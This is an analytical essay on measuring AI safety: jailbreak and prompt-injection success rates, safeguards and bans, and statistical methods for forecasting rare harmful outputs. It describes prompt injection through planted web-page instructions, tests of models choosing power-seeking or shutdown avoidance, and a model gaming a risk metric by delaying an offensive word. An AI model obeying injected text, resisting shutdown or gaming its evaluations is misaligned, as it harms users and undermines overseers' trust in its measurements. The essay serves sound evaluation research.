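Developers have good reason to think that attack tests overstate the danger to users, because many tests leave out the safeguards that users get. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on Astra without the classifiers it uses in its products. In Anthropic's browser test, the safeguards in use when Fable 5 came out cut the success rate of attacks on Mythos 5 from 29.7% to 6.5%, and an updated set cut it to zero. For Opus 5, Anthropic's strongest safeguards cut the rate from 3.70% to zero.

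These are large improvements, and any forecast for a real product should include them. But Anthropic developed the updated safeguards in response to the 6.5% result and then tested them on the same 129 scenarios. The absence of successful attacks is therefore strong evidence that the safeguards stop those attacks, and weaker evidence that they would stop attacks written to beat them. Even if new scenarios were of the same kind and had the same attackers, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a weakness in about 2% of them.

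Safeguards don't always help much, either. In the coding test, they lowered the share of successful attacks on Mythos 5 only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios with a success rose from eight to 11. Anthropic attributes the rise to scenarios that went from no successes in 200 attempts to one, which could easily be chance. Missing safeguards can't explain Astra's 8.5%, because Gray Swan tested a version that had them.

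Another reason is that companies can detect and ban attackers. Anthropic says its adaptive tests deliberately favour the attacker, who can practise on the test scenarios and try each one many times. Real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and every failed attempt may get them detected.

Detecting and banning attackers can greatly reduce their chance of success. Suppose each jailbreak attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, and each failed attempt has a 20% chance of getting the attacker banned. The attacker then has about a 5% chance of succeeding before being banned, compared with 63% over 100 attempts without detection. With ten accounts that the company doesn't link to each other, the chance rises to 39%. The success rate over 100 attempts is therefore far too pessimistic for a company with good monitoring, but about right for one with none.

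Bans are less useful against prompt injection, because the attacker may never open an account. As Anthropic points out, a single malicious instruction on a public web page can affect any agent that reads the page. If 1,000 agents read it, the attacker has made 1,000 attempts. A company may still notice the same text in many sessions and block it.

Selected attacks are also stronger than typical ones. Gray Swan's earlier set came from a competition in which people tried to attack leading models, and the organisers kept attacks that worked on many of them. Most attempts by ordinary users are presumably much cruder, so 8.5% would be a poor estimate of how often they succeed. But strong attacks can become common, because other people can copy in a minute an attack that may have taken an expert weeks to find.

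Models have also become harder to attack, as the drop from Sol to Astra shows. Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 in all three of Anthropic's adaptive tests. These comparisons are the best evidence on the defenders' side because the older and newer models faced the same test in each one.

A newer model isn't always safer than its predecessor, however. Mythos Preview had no failures in the coding test and failed on 5.9% of attempts in the browser test. Its successor, Mythos 5, failed on 0.45% of attempts in the coding test and 29.7% in the browser test, although it did better than Mythos Preview in Gray Swan's test over 100 attempts.

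Changes to the product can also obscure the trend. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the next model's safety report, notes another improvement against prompt injection. But Anthropic explains that in those tests, a classifier could pass a request to Opus 4.8 to answer instead of Fable 5.1. The resulting rate is the right one for users, who get the same arrangement, but it doesn't cleanly measure how much the new model improved.

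The defenders' points are a convincing argument against reading an attack success rate as the share of users who will come to harm. That share also depends on how many people attack, how skilled they are and how long they can continue, and none of these tests measures those factors. The points are less convincing as a reason to expect low rates to last, because people also look for ways around safeguards and monitoring.

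### Testing a rate against new attackers

To show that a rate holds, a developer needs attackers that had no influence on the system's training. OpenAI has done part of this. In each of its fixed jailbreak tests, half of the prompts came from an attacker that it hadn't used to generate training data. It also tested Astra against adaptive attackers that were new to Astra and quite different from the ones used in training, and Astra still did better than earlier models. Separate rates for the two halves of each fixed test would show how much of Astra's resistance carries over to an unfamiliar attacker. Similar refusal rates would suggest that the training works beyond the attacks Astra practised on, while a much lower rate on the unfamiliar half would suggest that Astra had mainly learned to resist the attacker used in training.

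A stronger test would use outsiders and the complete product. The developer would freeze the model and its safeguards, then recruit two groups of skilled people who had never attacked the system. Both would get the same tasks and amount of time, but the second group would also get the first group's notes. If the first group did no better than the developer's own testers, the published rate would have held up with different attackers. The difference between the groups would show how much sharing notes helps attackers.

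The results should include the attackers' success rate for each scenario at several numbers of attempts. If attackers reach 5% of their goals within 100 attempts and still only 5% within 1,000, they have probably run out of ideas for now. If the rate has risen to 20% by 1,000 attempts, the figure at 100 applies only to attackers who give up early.

Attackers keep learning after a test ends, so the developer would have to repeat it. Anthropic has run live bounties that invite people to attack its newest model, and in July it was setting one up for Opus 5. A bounty that stays open for months would be a good check, because participants choose their own cases and have a reason to keep trying. Anthropic would need to publish how many people took part and how many attempts they made, since a lack of successful attacks means little if hardly anyone tried.

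## How rare failures add up over millions of uses

Short safety tests can miss failures that are rare in ordinary use. Suppose a system fails on one request in 100,000, and neither the system nor the kind of request changes. A test of 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of finding no failures, but a million uses would produce about ten, and a billion would produce about 10,000.

### What a clean test rules out

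The *rule of three* gives the highest failure rate *p* at which *n* independent trials would still all pass at least 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

If a test of 1,000 requests finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. At a failure rate of 0.3%, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures.

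| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit, so the true rate could be far lower or even zero. But a developer who wants to promise at most one failure in a million uses needs about three million trials without a failure, or some other kind of evidence. A single failure in 1,000 trials raises the bound from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

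Measuring a rare failure rate takes more runs than setting an upper bound on it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that it takes about ten million runs to measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate.

### Two risks with the same average

Ordinary failures, like successful attacks, can be spread evenly across requests or concentrated in a few. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can mean that every request fails about once in 10,000 tries, or that one request in 10,000 always fails. Evaluators can't distinguish these cases from one answer per request, but they usually can by running the failed request again.

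| | Every request fails 1 time in 10,000 | 1 request in 10,000 always fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 requests, one answer each | One failure on average | One failure on average |
| One random request, 10,000 answers | 63% chance of a failure | 0.01% chance of a failure |
| The failed request, run again | Almost certainly passes | Fails again |
| What helps | Checking or repeating answers | Finding and repairing the bad request |

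For a question with a definite answer, a developer could run the model three times and take the majority answer. If every request fails 1 time in 10,000, this cuts the failure rate to about 3 in 100 million, but it doesn't help with a request that always fails.

Real failures can be heavily concentrated around a single value. Kim and colleagues changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. In three combinations of model and problem, one value accounted for 81–86% of the failures. The model gpt-oss-20b kept getting two-sevenths of a number wrong, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed at 35 × 43.

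These are among the most striking cases, and failures in some other pairs were spread much more evenly. The researchers also collected many answers and counted a failure only when most were wrong, which removes most random errors and makes the rest look more concentrated. Testers can still make use of this pattern. Kim and colleagues sampled failure-prone values more often, corrected for this with weights, and needed up to 156 times fewer runs for the same precision.

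### Forecasting the worst request

A clean test tells a developer more if it measures how close each request came to a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this with the *elicitation probability*, the chance that one fixed request produces a given bad output when someone samples the model once. They use it to forecast three things:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among *n* requests.
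- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of requests whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers each of the *n* requests once.

All three depend heavily on the few worst requests, and a test of 1,000 probably won't contain a request that turns up once in 100,000. The method therefore extrapolates from the worst requests that the test does contain:

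1. Draw the test requests from the same source as the requests expected in use, and measure each one's elicitation probability *p*.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, **ψ = −log(−log p)**, using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000, about one request in 1,000 should score as high as the top one, and one in 100 as high as the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares: **log(share of requests scoring above ψ) = aψ + b**.
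5. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of requests in use. This gives **ψ = −(log n + b)/a**, which converts back to a probability as **p = exp(−exp(−ψ))**.

A score can be any number, but it always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so the line can't forecast a risk above 100%. Extreme value theory, which studies the largest of many random values, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three types of curve. For one of them, the Gumbel, the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues argue loosely that elicitation probabilities should be of this type, but the better reason to use the line is that it often fits.

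Suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests and expects 100,000 after deployment. Suppose also that the highest elicitation probability in the test is 1%, the tenth highest is 0.01%, and those ranked between them lie on the line connecting the two. Then *a* is −3.32 and *b* is −11.98.

| How rare the request is | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (tenth highest in the test) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
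| 1 in 1,000 (highest in the test) | −1.53 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −0.83 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.14 | 32% |

If the developer samples one answer to each test request, they have about a 98% chance of seeing no failure. Yet among 100,000 requests, the riskiest is forecast to have a 32% chance of producing the bad output each time it is tried. Someone who found that request and tried it five times would have about an 85% chance of getting the bad output at least once. About ten of the 100,000 requests would each have more than a 10% chance of producing it on a single try.

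If the line holds, answering each of the 100,000 requests once would produce about six failures on average, so the chance of at least one is over 99%. The rule of three, applied to the same test, which had no failures, would allow between 0 and 300. The forecast is much narrower because it uses the near misses, but its accuracy depends on the line.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, because they could calculate this without sampling thousands of answers. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each, meaning the model before its training as an assistant.

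The researchers used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sizes of test and deployment, 72% of their forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. They compared their method with a *log-normal* baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so depends mainly on ordinary requests. The typical errors below are averaged on a logarithmic scale.

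| Misuse forecast | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Factor of 47 | Factor of 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | Factor of 19 | Factor of 330 |

The forecasts had a typical error of a factor of 47, but 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Most of those misses probably matter little, because the probability of producing one exact sentence is often tiny. In absolute terms, the average errors were below two percentage points.

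The direction of the errors matters more, since an underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The straight-line method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time, so the straight-line method tends to overestimate the risk, at least on these requests.

Whether that lean is desirable depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared ways to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in very small models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Their method usually performed best when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. A developer screening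 for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the older method and accept the false alarms.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic test in which they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test but rose above 50% in the simulated deployment, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

To test forecasts of misaligned actions, the researchers wrote about 100,000 system prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it multiple-choice questions on topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The worst-query forecasts were off by an average of five percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. However, a model's choice between two written options may not predict its actions well.

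None of these experiments went beyond a thousandfold increase in volume. Going from 1,000 test requests to a billion uses would be a millionfold increase, and nobody has checked that the line stays straight that far out.

### When the test misses a rare kind of request

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) present the main challenge to the method in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, where they tested it on real user messages. They took WildChat conversations marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

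The test and deployment messages came from the same source, so a change in the kind of request can't explain this. But a random sample can still miss a rare kind of request. Suppose one request in 5,000 uses an unusual trick that works very well. A test of 1,000 requests has an 82% chance of including no such requests, while 100,000 uses will include about 20. If the test misses them, its ten highest scores describe only ordinary requests, and the line greatly underestimates the real risk.

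Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast's error into parts. Chance usually raises the forecast when the line is fitted to only ten scores, a bend in the tail can raise or lower it, and a missing kind of request always lowers it. This may be why Jones and colleagues saw mostly overestimates, since their requests for each substance came from a single set of instructions to one model and were probably more alike than messages from thousands of real people.

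Testing more requests helps if the rare kind of request is common enough to show up. With 15,000 requests, the chance of missing the one-in-5,000 trick falls to 5%, by the rule of three. Fitting a better curve to the same 1,000 scores wouldn't help, because those scores contain no information about the trick.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. They split a large set of requests into a small simulated test and a large simulated deployment, measure the forecast's error, and train the model to reduce it. In their two main experiments, this reduced the worst-case risk and cut the squared error on new requests by factors of about 14 and 60. On the toxic messages, a gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The largest language model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method works on leading models. A model could also learn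 to lower its measured score without becoming safer, for example by putting the offensive word later in its reply.

### Asking the same question again

A forecast also needs accurate elicitation probabilities, and the chance of one exact sentence leaves out every other wording of the same harmful advice. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measure the chance of any harmful answer. They adjust the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample answers from the altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than running the original model until it fails, but it requires access to the model's weights.

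They also counted failures by sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once with its most likely words. Over 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

An automated judge counted these, and its rare mistakes also add up. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if the model never failed. But when the same judge checked another model, Olmo-3-7B, it found harmful answers to only 17.9% of requests, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the 74%.

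Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size. The order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request, and by 10,000 Llama had given harmful answers to 74% of requests and Qwen to 64%. This can happen when one model's failures are concentrated in fewer requests than the other's. The average failure rate is the better comparison if most users ask once, but the share of requests that eventually fail matters more if users can keep regenerating answers.

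Small changes in wording can also affect how often a model gives harmful answers. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite. That is the highest of 25 estimates, so a typical rewrite would be less dangerous. But a test that uses only one wording of each question could easily miss the risky wordings.

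*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* describes a simpler test that uses no altered models or extrapolation. It uses 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. A shallow test samples three answers to each prompt. The deep test samples 100 answers at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. The *temperature* setting controls how randomly the model chooses words.

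In the shallow test, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS scored 0.989. In the deep test at temperature 0, Gemma failed about two and a half times as often. The gap widened, but GPT-OSS was ahead both times, so these numbers don't show a reversal like the one between Llama and Qwen. The size of the gap also depends on what counts as a failure:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma, per 100,000 answers | GPT-OSS, per 100,000 answers | Ratio |
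|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Also answers that don't clearly refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Gemma often responded to a harmful request without clearly refusing it, whereas GPT-OSS more often produced nonsense. The top row is the relevant one for someone worried about dangerous advice, but a company that wants a working product might also care about the nonsense. These rates are all for risky prompts, not everyday use.

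The difference between the shallow and deep scores needs cautious interpretation, because taking more samples makes an average more precise but doesn't make the expected average worse. Under the shallow test's scoring rules, Gemma would score about 0.88 and GPT-OSS about 0.92 on the deep test's labels. Both tests used the same prompts and temperature, so something besides the number of samples must have differed, perhaps how the judge applied the rules. However, the share of prompts with at least one failure can only rise with more samples, and the deep test found failures on more prompts for every model.

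### More uses and new uses

The rule of three, the straight-line forecast and repeated sampling all rely on the requests in the test. They can help estimate the effect of more requests of the same kinds, but not of new kinds, such as those that follow when an assistant gains the ability to send messages. Jones and colleagues left such changes out of their study, along with attackers who adapt to the model.

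The forecast can be much less accurate when test requests differ from real ones. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, attackers tried to get a model to reveal a password. When the test contained only the mildest kind of attack and deployment contained the other kinds, the forecast's squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two pools of requests can be almost identical by standard overall measures and still differ greatly in their worst cases. So a developer can't rule out this problem by showing that test requests resemble real ones on average.

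Methods that generate their own prompts have the same limit. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models produce extremely long or repetitive output, with as few as 200 runs. The prompts are strings of words chosen by a mathematical rule, so the method can compare models on equal terms. Eshra and colleagues warn that the results don't estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment, and the results vary substantially with the source of the prompts.

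If only the proportions of different kinds of request change, a developer can adjust the forecast. Suppose high-scoring requests will be at most ten times as common in use as in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis implies that the developer should then forecast for ten times as many requests. In the invented example, forecasting for a million requests instead of 100,000 raises the worst-query forecast from 32% to 56%. This adjustment doesn't work for a kind of request that is missing from the test, because its test frequency is zero and multiplying that by any number still gives zero.

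The developer needs a sample of any new kind of work. It could give the new permission to a small group of users, have a person approve each consequential action, and collect about 1,000 of their tasks. It could then run each task many times in a copy of the system where actions have no real effects, and estimate how often the task goes wrong. A separate line for each class of task would show which permissions are the most dangerous, and combining these lines with the expected number of tasks in each class would give a forecast of failures in the wider release.

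At 100 runs per task, this would take 100,000 runs, which is expensive when each run takes an agent hours. Jones and colleagues suggest taking fewer samples by stopping early on requests that clearly won't be among the ten worst. Angell and colleagues note that longer conversations also require a model of how users respond.

The developer could keep checking the forecast after release, as Jones and colleagues propose. If the first 10,000 real tasks produce scores well above the line, the test probably missed a dangerous kind of task. The developer could then restrict the permission and study those tasks before the next 990,000 arrive.
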